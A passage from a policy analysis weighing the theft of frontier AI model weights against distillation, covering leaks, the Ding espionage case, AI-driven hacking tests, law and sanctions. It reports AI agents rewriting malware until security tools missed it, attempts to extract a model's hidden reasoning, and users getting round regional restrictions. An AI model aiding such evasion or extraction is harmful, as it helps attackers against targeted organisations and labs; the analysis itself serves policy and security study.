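| Meta, March 2023 | Weights of LLaMA | Unidentified person | Anyone who downloaded them | The files circulated openly |
| Mistral, January 2024 | Weights of an early model | A customer's employee | Anyone who downloaded them | Mistral's chief executive confirmed it |
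| OpenAI staff, 2024 | None known | A suspected Chinese hacking group | Unknown | OpenAI's own account |
| xAI, 2025 | Confidential files, according to xAI | A former engineer, according to xAI | OpenAI, according to xAI | Civil lawsuit |
| OpenAI's customers, November 2025 | Names, email addresses and similar details | Unidentified hacker of a supplier | Unknown | OpenAI's own account |

RAND is probably referring to the Meta and Mistral cases when it says that one of the most capable models of its time has leaked irreversibly at least once, and arguably twice. Meta had already shared LLaMA's weights with approved researchers, and Mistral had shared its model's weights with early customers. The leaks show how quickly a company can lose control of weights it distributes, but they provide little evidence about how hard it is to steal weights from a lab's own servers.

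In July 2024, The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023 and copied details from employees' discussions of new technology, but hadn't reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They may well be right, but nobody has publicly identified the hacker.

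In October 2024, OpenAI described a phishing attempt by a group called SweetSpecter, which it suspected of operating from China. The hackers posed as ChatGPT users who needed help and sent employees malicious attachments. OpenAI said its systems had stopped the messages before they reached corporate inboxes. The group's suspected base in China doesn't establish that the Chinese government was behind the attempt.

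xAI's lawsuit of August 2025 accused the engineer of copying files about its Grok models before he was due to join OpenAI. OpenAI replied to a later suit by saying that it had no interest in other labs' trade secrets. If xAI's account is right, the risk from insiders includes people who simply move to a rival across town. In the November 2025 case, a hacker broke into Mixpanel, a company that analysed website traffic for OpenAI. OpenAI said the hacker didn't get customers' prompts, passwords or API keys, though names and email addresses are useful for phishing.

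An intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, seems to be a different kind of case. OpenAI mentions it in a 2026 announcement about GPT-6 Astra only to say that Astra wasn't involved. This suggests that another AI model was involved, and doesn't point to espionage by a state.

### The conviction of Linwei Ding

Ding's case is the best documented because prosecutors had to present their evidence to a jury. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded the files to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. At the assumed limit of one gigabyte a day, 2,000 pages of text would take about nine minutes to transfer, so a system designed to protect weights wouldn't have stopped him.

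The files described Google's TPUs, its networking cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They didn't include a model's weights, as far as the prosecutors' description shows. They would have helped someone trying to build a data centre for training large models.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and then set up his own AI company in China. He told investors he would base an AI supercomputer on Google's designs, with some changes. He moved the files onto his own computer in December 2023 and left Google within two weeks.

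In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Prosecutors said he had intended to benefit two organisations controlled by the Chinese government, and pointed to his application for a government talent programme in Shanghai. But in August the judge threw out all seven espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

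The judge upheld Ding's trade secret convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) describes the sanctions as a response to the theft.

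Citing Ding as a convicted Chinese spy is therefore out of date. The guilty verdict for stealing Google's secrets still stands, but the evidence suggests he took them for his own business plans. A state might still have benefited if those plans had worked, but no court has found that the Chinese government asked for the files or received them.

### What silence can show

No frontier lab appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of one of its closed models. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI is about distillation, so it is poor evidence of whether theft has occurred.

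A lack of public reports is weak evidence that thefts aren't happening, because the most skilled thefts are the least likely to become public. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lab may not notice a theft, since copying files leaves the originals in place. If it does notice, it may keep quiet to protect its reputation or an investigation. OpenAI kept even a fairly limited breach from the public for more than a year.

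If someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a frontier model, and a 20% chance that such a theft would be public by now, then hearing of no theft should lower their estimate only to about 26%. If they thought a theft would have a 90% chance of being public, their estimate should fall to about 4%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people with the same evidence can disagree so strongly. The experts' comments suggest that the chance of disclosure is closer to the lower figure, at least for the most capable states.

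A company that sold a stolen American model as its own would probably have a product about as good as the original. The Chinese model Kimi K3 did poorly in hacking tests, so it is unlikely to be a stolen American model. Test results are much weaker evidence about theft by governments, because an intelligence agency with a stolen model would have no reason to offer it to the public or let British and American officials test it.

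### How AI has changed the cost of breaking in

When RAND published its study in 2024, an attack on a well-defended company still needed skilled people. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help. The network, Zero Energy, was the institute's hardest test and had strong security controls and no deliberate weak spot.

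It spent five months building the network with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
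| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A human security expert charging $100 an hour would earn $168 in less than two hours. The models also tested their own theories about the network and built or repaired the tools they needed, which the institute hadn't seen in its earlier tests.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer couldn't expect the same results. A frontier lab has people looking for intruders, so an attack that cost $168 in the test might fail immediately there.

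Other tests suggest that the improvement extends beyond this network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on current commercial software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. On easy tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On medium tasks, the rates were 30% and 15%.

Progress has also repeatedly been faster than forecast. The British institute estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months, or just under threefold growth a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, and newer models have since exceeded that trend too.

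A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities if, for example, it can find zero-days in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at its launch in November, and the institute said its own results supported the rating.

Cheap attacks are more practical to repeat. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success and would cost $16,800 in total at the median price. Against a frontier lab, the attempts wouldn't be independent, because each failure could alert the defenders. Repeated attempts are more promising against hundreds of small suppliers and employees' home computers, where nobody may be watching. If a lab has improved its own defences, its contractors could be the easier way in.

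The most capable states probably gain less from AI than other attackers do. They already have hackers and reusable zero-days, so one more operation took little extra effort or money even before AI. Criminal groups and smaller countries had far less of this capability. If AI gives them some of the abilities that RAND associated with leading state hackers, a lab at SL3 will face more attackers that its defences weren't designed to stop.

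Those attackers still need a model that will help them. Closed models have safeguards, so an attacker might turn to open-weight models. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 evaluations, these trailed the frontier by six to ten months on cyber tasks. The institute's more recent evaluations found a smaller lag, but it warns that open models may not match the latest jumps in ability as quickly. Anyone who stole the weights of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra could remove its safeguards and use it to attack the next target.

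AI does less to reduce the other obstacles to theft. A hardware limit of one gigabyte a day slows AI and human intruders equally, and a stolen model needs the same chips however the thief got it. Labs can also use their newest models to look for flaws in their own systems, often months before outsiders have access to anything as good. That gives them an advantage in fixing software, but it doesn't help much against an employee who already has permission to read the files.

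## What laws and sanctions do to the cost of each route

An employee who copies a lab's weights for a foreign company commits a serious crime under American law. It is much less clear what law a company breaks when it trains a model on answers it bought from a transfer station. The law therefore makes theft riskier than distillation, but mainly for people American police can arrest.

### Why intellectual property law fits distillation badly

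Copyright protects works with human authors. A lab's source code can qualify, but Sokhansanj points out that distillation copies the model's answers, not the code. Copyright covers those answers only if a person contributed enough to them. If labs could own the answers without that contribution, they would control how other people used text that nobody at the lab wrote.

A lab that sued a distiller for copying its text would also have to overcome an argument that its own industry relies on and the US government supports. On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department told the court hearing The New York Times' case against OpenAI that training on copyrighted text is fair use, which requires no permission. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) contrasts this with the security agencies' condemnation of distillation about a week later. The positions are compatible if the government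 objects only to the fake accounts.

Patents don't help labs much either. A distiller doesn't need to use the teacher model's patented design or training method, and Sokhansanj notes that the labs haven't claimed patent infringement.

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. Private weights and unpublished training methods fit this description well, but a model's ordinary answers don't, because anyone with an account can get them.

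### The case for trade secret law

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, agrees that copyright doesn't work but thinks trade secret law does. On this view, access to a frontier model isn't really public, because customers have to log in, pay, and accept usage limits and terms of service, and the secret is the behaviour that millions of answers reveal together rather than any single answer.

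This argument has some support in *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over the mass collection of life insurance quotes from the internet. The defendants had allegedly collected enough of Compulife's database to compete with the company. Sokhansanj replies that the case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. The difference is important because each quote reveals part of the database, so enough quotes can reproduce it, but no number of answers from Claude gives a distiller Claude's weights.

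Labs have a better claim over hidden reasoning, which they encrypt and train their models not to reveal. Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if distillers could obtain this reasoning in full, and Anthropic and OpenAI now say some have. But that claim wouldn't cover the many exchanges in which distillers received only ordinary answers.

A court would also have to decide whether the distiller used improper means. Federal trade secret law treats misrepresentation as improper but allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. The lab would point to the false names on the accounts, and the distiller would say it had only studied the product. Poor security could also hurt the lab's case. A distiller's lawyer could quote Fedasiuk, who calls the labs' APIs "embarrassingly porous", to argue that the lab hadn't made reasonable efforts to protect its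 secrets.

One recent lawsuit claimed that jailbreaking, or using prompts to get around a model's safeguards, was trade secret theft. The parties settled before the court ruled on that claim.

### Broken terms and fake accounts

Distillation often breaks the provider's terms of service. The provider can then close the account or sue for breach of contract, but breaking the terms isn't a crime in itself. For a lawsuit to succeed, the provider has to identify the account's real user and collect damages from a company that may have no assets in the United States.

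The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer hadn't violated the Act by looking up a licence plate in a police database for money, because he had permission to open those records and only his purpose was wrong. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid account doesn't usually violate the Act by training a rival model on the original model's answers.

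Sokhansanj argues that once a lab has banned a customer, returning through false accounts, misrepresented credentials or proxies could violate the CFAA. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records.

A distiller who uses a stolen API key is in much the same position as those defendants. The case would also be fairly strong against a company that switched to a second pool of accounts after a ban, as Alibaba allegedly did. It is less clear whether the Act covers someone in a blocked country who opens a first account under a false name, since the provider has never banned that person individually. The Act is even harder to apply to a lab that only buys transcripts, because that lab doesn't access the provider's computers.

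CNAS adds that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud and handling the payments may be money laundering. But the people responsible are often spread across several countries. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. Their customers were making deepfake pornography rather than distilling models, but a reseller who served distillers could be just as hard to pursue.

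### Theft breaks clearer laws

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 punishes trade secret theft with up to ten years in prison, or up to 15 if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. It covers anyone who copies a lab's private weights or internal documents, including employees who had permission to open the files, whom the CFAA may not reach after *Van Buren*. Foreign benefit is harder to prove, and the judge threw out Linwei Ding's espionage convictions on this point.

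The risk of punishment depends heavily on where the thief lives. An engineer in California can go to prison, but a hacker working for an intelligence agency in Beijing probably won't. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* notes that criminal charges against people in China would be hard to enforce under any of these laws. This also protects distillers in Hangzhou. Criminal law therefore raises the cost of recruiting an insider in America, but does much less to deter hacking or distillation from China.

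The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule added export controls on model weights. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule initially covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and companies would have needed authorisation to send the weights to many countries. Prosecutors could have charged a thief who sent weights to one of those countries with illegal export, without proving that a foreign government benefited. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*.

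### What Washington has done since April 2026

Most of the new measures target distillation or chips, so they do little to make theft more expensive.

| Measure | Latest known status | Effect on the cost of distilling | Effect on the cost of stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | Issued in April | Small increase if it improves detection | Almost none |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Passed a House committee in April; not law by mid-November | Potentially large, if the president imposed sanctions | Almost none |
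| Blacklisting of DeepSeek and others | Held back in June | None so far | None so far |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted by 30 June | Very large while they lasted | Almost none |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Proposed in October | Small increase if labs adopt its standards | Almost none |
| Limits on Chinese use of American chips abroad | In force since 19 November | Increase, because the student model needs training | Increase for large-scale use of a stolen model |

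NSTM-4, signed by White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, promises to tell American companies who is distilling their models and how. It also promises to help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign distillers accountable. Uren mocks the last promise because it commits the government only to exploring. The memo imposes no penalty. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says the State Department reportedly told its diplomats the day after the memo to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

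The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would give the government 180 days to identify the foreign companies responsible for distillation campaigns and the networks supplying their fraudulent accounts. The government would publish a list of attackers and decide whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. The president could also freeze the attackers' assets but wouldn't have to. According to Just Security, this discretion is useful because the president could offer to withhold sanctions if a lab stopped its distillation campaign.

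The public list could also provide evidence that doesn't come from the labs making the accusations. But critics quoted in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) worry that the bill asks for too little evidence and relies too much on breaches of terms of service. A lab could then influence who counts as an attacker by rewriting its terms. The critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and they want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation.

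The bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously on 22 April, and supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass it. Even if it had become law on 1 December, the first assessment wouldn't have been due until the end of May 2027. By then, a lab four to eight months behind could have copied much of what today's models can do.

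The government could have used the Entity List without a new law. In mid-June, Reuters reported that more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were due to be added to it. According to Uren, the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction labs that had built their models on "theft". Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026) warned that such threats could derail AI talks between the two countries.

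The export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were far more drastic. Uren thinks they probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls. Such controls can keep a model's answers from distillers, but a thief can still try to steal the weights from the lab's servers.

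Congress has also considered a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST would first have to write a definition of a distillation attack that excludes ordinary work on open models. One sponsor, Representative Pat Harrigan, says China may prefer to stay six to 12 months behind and copy American models for 5 to 10% of the cost.

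The government has been more willing to act on chips. The Business Times reports that, since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has used licence requirements to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The rule makes it more expensive to train a student model or to sell a stolen model widely, but it hardly affects an intelligence agency that wants to run a stolen model in secret.

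On 24 November, the Commerce Department added Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex and six companies linked to the chip buyer Megaspeed to the Entity List (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026). The department's stated reason was the risk that they would divert AI chips, not distillation. Alibaba will contest the listing and says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, 2026).

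No Chinese lab appears to have faced sanctions specifically for distillation so far. By contrast, Ding's theft did lead to sanctions in October.

### Whether sanctions would work

CNAS wants the president to declare a national emergency over distillation and use emergency economic powers in stages. The government would first freeze the assets of resellers and forbid American companies to provide AI services to the labs responsible. If the labs continued, it would freeze their assets too. CNAS would combine these sanctions with shared detection by companies and the NSA.

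The emergency powers would fill a gap in the Entity List. The Commerce Department doesn't treat access to a model through an API as an export, so an American company may still be able to answer a blacklisted lab's requests. CNAS also wants Congress to close this gap permanently with the Remote Access Security Act. A ban on providing services would change little for Anthropic, which already refuses to serve Chinese labs, but it would give cloud platforms and routing services a stronger reason to find out who their customers are.

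The existing blacklist may do little to deter distillation. The US government listed Zhipu in January 2025 over its alleged help to China's military, but Anthropic says Zhipu ran a distillation campaign in June and July 2026. This isn't a fair test of sanctions aimed at distillation, because stopping wouldn't have got Zhipu off the list. Just Security's phased plan would set clear conditions for lifting the pressure, such as dismantling the fake accounts.

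Sanctions could cost a large company far more than higher token prices would. The answers from Alibaba's alleged campaign would have cost about $1 million on the grey market, so doubling the price would add only another $1 million. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, so it has American investors to lose. To use invented figures, if sanctions would cost it $1 billion, avoiding a 1% chance of them would be worth $10 million. A small lab with no American investors or customers would have much less to lose.

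Sanctions would have drawbacks for the United States as well. Just Security warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. Freezing a lab's assets could also create legal problems for American companies that have built products on its open-weight models.

Fedasiuk supports sanctions but wants an independent body to verify the accusations first, because the evidence has come from the labs making them. Fedasiuk would base the penalties on fraud, not on how good a Chinese model is or whether its developer used distillation. Fedasiuk expects determined labs to keep using intermediaries in other countries, but thinks sanctions could force them into slower and more expensive channels.

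Sokhansanj would rather help labs detect fraudulent accounts and build cases under the CFAA. Sanctions might punish distillers, but Sokhansanj doubts they would do as much to stop distillation. Sokhansanj worries more that calling distillation trade secret theft for national security reasons would change the law for everyone, so that a lab could use the same argument to sue an American competitor that had learned from its public answers. Sokhansanj wants the government to hold off on stronger measures until CAISI has studied how dangerous distillation is.

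Uren doubts that the government can do much to the grey market, because distillers are only some of its customers. If one reseller closes, another can serve its customers. Uren thinks action against named companies is more promising, but doubts that Washington will risk its wider relationship with China to take it. The decision to hold back the June listings supports that doubt.

The clearest reported setback for a distiller came from the labs' own defences. Zhipu delayed its GLM-5.5 model, which it had planned to release in November. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027.

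## Whether the limits of distillation make theft more attractive

If safeguards against distillation like those that reportedly helped delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 keep improving, Chinese labs will have to get American capabilities some other way or do without them. Theft becomes more attractive only if a stolen model gives the thief enough beyond what distillation could provide.

### When theft pays

A government considering a theft can compare the likely gain with the cost. Theft pays if

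*p* × *v* × *g* > *C* + *F*.

Here *p* is the chance of success and *g* is the gap, or how many months the stolen model is ahead of the best distilled model the government can get. Each month of that gap is worth *v*. The operation costs *C*, and *F* stands for expected penalties, such as sanctions or the loss of a valuable spy.

Suppose an attempt has a 20% chance of success, each month is worth 1, and the cost and expected penalties add up to 1.5.

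| Gap in months | Expected gain | After costs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| 6 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| 7.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.8 | +0.3 |
| 12 | 2.4 | +0.9 |

These numbers are invented, so the threshold of 7.5 months isn't a forecast. But they show how limits on distillation could change only some governments' decisions about theft. This government still has no reason to steal if better API defences widen the gap from four months to six, but it does if they widen it from seven to nine. A government with experienced hackers and a total cost of 0.5 would find theft worthwhile at 2.5 months, so it would probably steal however well distillation worked.

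The chance of success matters as much as the gap. At a 10% chance, the threshold rises to 15 months, and at 50% it falls to three. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that frontier labs' security doesn't match the capabilities of their most advanced internal models. If that's right, the models with the largest gap may be easier to steal than they should be.

### What widens the gap

Holding a model back directly widens the gap. In the example, a Chinese lab six months behind the best public American model loses 0.3 by stealing that model, but gains 0.3 by stealing an unreleased model from the same American lab that is three months further ahead. A thief who could steal either would therefore choose the unreleased model.

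Safeguards can also make a public model harder to distil. When a request to Claude Fable 5 triggers its safeguards, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. At launch, users were told when this happened, unless the system suspected distillation. A distiller could therefore have paid for Fable's answers and unknowingly trained on Opus's. If the safeguards caught every distillation request, Fable would be as hard to distil as an unreleased model.

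Account bans and hidden reasoning widen the gap less predictably, because a distiller may find other accounts or another teacher model. Chip controls also widen it, because they make a competitive student harder to train but have little effect on an intelligence agency that runs a stolen model in secret.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argued that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in chip controls and disrupting distillation. In the example, the gain from theft would then be between 0.9 and 3.3. Anthropic wants the lead for reasons that include more time for safety work and a stronger position in talks with China. But a lead that large would make American weights much more valuable to steal, so labs would need better security.

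The gap may not grow much. According to War on the Rocks, a national security publication, stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress without ending it, because Chinese labs do serious research of their own, such as Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating agents. Open-weight models also limit the gap, since anyone can download them.

### The case that limits lead to theft

Few writers argue outright that blocking distillation would lead to theft. Covino and Delaney come close in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. They argue that unreleased models are the most valuable target for China because they could improve its cyber operations and speed up its AI research. But they don't claim that China would want these models because distillation had become harder. Their article predates the large campaigns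 that Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* says that a country close behind the front would have to steal internal models to reach it, because waiting for their release means losing months. Distillation involves the same delay, since a distiller also has to wait for the release.

The value of those months may be rising. In the short post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee gives the example of an internal OpenAI model that makes AI research five times faster. A country that stole it could speed up its own research and might overtake its rival. Banerjee thinks a model that didn't help with research might not be worth much more than an open-weight model released a few months later.

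Faster research raises the value of each month in the decision rule. If a month is worth 2 instead of 1, the threshold falls from 7.5 months to 3.75, and even a four-month gap makes theft slightly profitable. The gap can also grow. If American labs make two months of progress each month while Chinese labs make one, a six-month gap becomes 12 months in half a year.

A short lead could also be valuable in cyber operations. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared China's position to sharpening swords while the other side mounts a Gatling gun. A government that feels this vulnerable may want a stolen model for defence as well as attack.

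Past restrictions give some support to the argument. Just Security describes how Chinese firms responded to chip controls with stockpiling, smuggling, front companies and foreign data centres, and treats distillation as the latest workaround. If Washington blocked distillation too, the firms could turn to theft next. But most of these workarounds let companies obtain chips or computing power through commercial channels. Stealing weights takes different skills and carries a greater risk of a diplomatic crisis, so the earlier workarounds don't show that the same companies would do it.

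American policy could also make theft more attractive to companies that already distill. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the White House accused Chinese companies of stealing American technology, citing distillation by Moonshot. If Washington punishes distillation as severely as it would punish the theft of weights, a company that already expects to be punished for distilling has less to lose by stealing weights too. Penalties for theft deter it best when they are clearly heavier than those for distillation.

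### Whether to leave the cheaper route open

If blocking distillation might provoke theft, one response would be to tolerate some distillation. Interconnected suggests this for a different reason, that a lab copying a teacher model will tend to stay behind it, although a student model can surpass its teacher through reinforcement learning. Tolerating distillation would also keep the gap between the two models smaller, which would reduce the reward for theft.

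The decision rule can show when this would help. Suppose that with distillation, a Chinese lab stays seven months behind, and theft is not quite worthwhile. American labs then tighten their APIs, and the gap grows to eight months. Theft is now worthwhile, and has a 20% chance of closing the gap entirely. The Chinese lab's average lag becomes 80% of eight months, or 6.4 months, so tightening the APIs has left it closer to the American labs than before.

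If the gap had grown to nine months instead, the average lag would be 7.2 months. Theft would still be worthwhile, but the defences would leave the Chinese lab slightly further behind on average than tolerating distillation would. Very effective API defences are therefore less likely to backfire than weak ones that barely push a government past its threshold.

The risk is still large despite that average, because the thief would have a one in five chance of getting everything the model can do, without safeguards. A lab that restricts distillation can reduce this risk by also improving the security of its weights. If the chance of success fell from 20% to 10%, theft wouldn't be worthwhile at a nine-month lag, and the Chinese lab would stay nine months behind. This seems better than leaving distillation open, which would certainly give away some capability to prevent a theft that may never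 happen.

### Easier targets come first

A distiller that runs into strong safeguards will probably try a less protected teacher model before it turns to theft. In 2026, while preparing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu switched to models with weaker safeguards after Fable's safeguards foiled its attempt to copy cyber skills. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers used public lists of software flaws to write capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a test system to find hidden text.

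Zhipu's researchers then had another American lab's best model solve the challenges and used mainly Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the answers. The account comes from the company whose safeguards it makes look effective, but it is unusual in describing both the obstacle and the response.

Anthropic describes a case outside distillation in which a user accepted a worse model, as Zhipu had done. A researcher abroad who was studying dangerous strains of bird flu got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. All of them went to the weakest class of models, because the stronger models' safeguards block such work. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help.

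The gap in the decision rule grows less than the failed attempt on Fable would suggest, because the other lab's model was easier to distill. If distilling Fable would have left Zhipu five months behind and distilling the other lab's model left it six, Fable's safeguards added only one month. The effect would be larger if every American lab had equally good safeguards. The incentive to steal therefore depends on the least protected strong model as well as the best protected one.

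The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot extracted a lot of Fable data, though Anthropic's own report doesn't support this. If the agencies are right, some labs didn't need to change targets.

Distillers also have legal alternatives. A Chinese lab can distill another Chinese company's model that was itself trained on American models' answers. CNAS warns that this lets one successful distillation campaign benefit many Chinese developers. A lab can also pay people to write new training data. A researcher at a Chinese lab told Interconnected that their team had tried domestic data suppliers and found the work poor, but Interconnected expects better suppliers to appear if labs need them, because the business is easy to enter. Large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance can also use data from their own products.

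These alternatives are slower than copying the best American model or give worse results, but they can still deter theft if the remaining gap is too small to justify it.

### Companies distil, intelligence services steal

The decision rule treats a country as one decision-maker, but distillation and theft usually involve different organisations. Moonshot wants a model it can sell, while an intelligence service wants secrets or access to foreign networks. When OpenAI improves its defences, it makes distillation harder for Moonshot, but the intelligence service may not notice.

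Losing access to models for distillation would lead to theft only if someone decided to steal in response. A lab could ask the state for help, or officials could decide that the lab's setback was a national problem. Mahmood thinks nationalising the industry would make this easier, because researchers could tell spies which American techniques they needed and "shop" for them. China has taken some steps in that direction, such as collecting the passports of DeepSeek's researchers, but most of its leading labs are still private companies that compete with one another.

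Chinese intelligence has worked for industry before. Mahmood describes how Yanjun Xu, an intelligence officer, ran a campaign between about 2013 and 2018 to steal aircraft engine designs from American and French companies. Xu recruited people inside the companies and coordinated hacking attempts, and a federal jury convicted him in 2021. The case shows that the Chinese state can steal technology that its manufacturers need, so the division between companies and spies doesn't rule out theft as a substitute for distillation.

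Intellectual property theft long predates the dispute over distillation. Lawfare describes 20 years of Chinese theft, ranging from economic inducements to cyber espionage. Linwei Ding took Google's files in 2022 and 2023, before any of the large distillation campaigns that Anthropic has counted. Mahmood, writing in April 2026, says Ding worked with Chinese intelligence officers and meant the secrets for Chinese companies and China's national AI programme, but a judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions that August. Limits on distillation can't have caused these cases, but they could still increase the number of attempts or change what thieves look for.

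Mahmood also cites interviews in which people at American AI companies reportedly said that foreign states regularly steal frontier weights. This is hearsay, and the distillation campaigns give some reason to doubt that Chinese labs receive such weights. One lab tried more than 12,000 ways to extract Claude's reasoning. With Claude's weights, it could have run the model itself and read the reasoning directly.

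A lab with stolen weights might still use Claude's API to free up its own chips, but it wouldn't need to trick the model into revealing its reasoning. So either the weights Chinese labs most wanted hadn't been stolen, or whoever stole them didn't share them. If the thieves didn't share them, the theft wouldn't reduce the labs' demand for distillation.

Intelligence services can also use American models under false names instead of distilling or stealing them. Anthropic found a group, apparently the Russian state hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, using Claude to run much of an espionage campaign. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and rewrote it until it was no longer detected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

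For work like this, a state needs access to a capable model but doesn't need to own one. Stolen weights would let it work in secret and without safeguards, and Anthropic couldn't ban it. Theft becomes more attractive as labs get better at detecting such users, even if nothing changes for distillers.

### Stolen weights age and need chips

In the example, each month of gap is equally valuable, but a stolen model loses its advantage as other models improve. If distilled models close the gap by one month each month, a model stolen four months ahead has an average lead of two months over four months, while a model stolen 12 months ahead has an average lead of six months over a year. Multiplying the average lead by its duration gives 8 for the first model and 72 for the second, so a gap three times as long is worth nine times as much.

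Delays make this difference larger. If the thief needs two months to extract the weights and run the model, the totals fall to 2 and 50. Ageing therefore weakens the case for theft when distillation works well and the gap is short, but much less when the gap is a year. A government that wants to find software flaws before anyone can fix them may also get what it needs from the stolen model within weeks.

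A thief with too few chips would also get less of a research speedup from a stolen model. Banerjee's model might make research five times faster at OpenAI, which has enough computing power to test the model's ideas. Suppose a research project takes ten months, half spent on thinking and programming and half on running experiments. If the stolen model makes the thinking and programming five times faster but the thief gets no more chips, the project still takes six months, so research is only about 1.7 times as fast.

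Anthropic argues in *2028* that labs need computing power to discover better algorithms. It cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. If so, China, which has the strongest reason to steal a research model, may lack the computing power to use it well. A stolen model could still be worth having, because saving four months per project adds up over many projects.

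Weights also reveal little about how to build the next model, but Banerjee notes that if a lab trained its model on internal documents, a thief might learn some of the lab's secrets by asking the model about them.

### How theft and distillation can help each other

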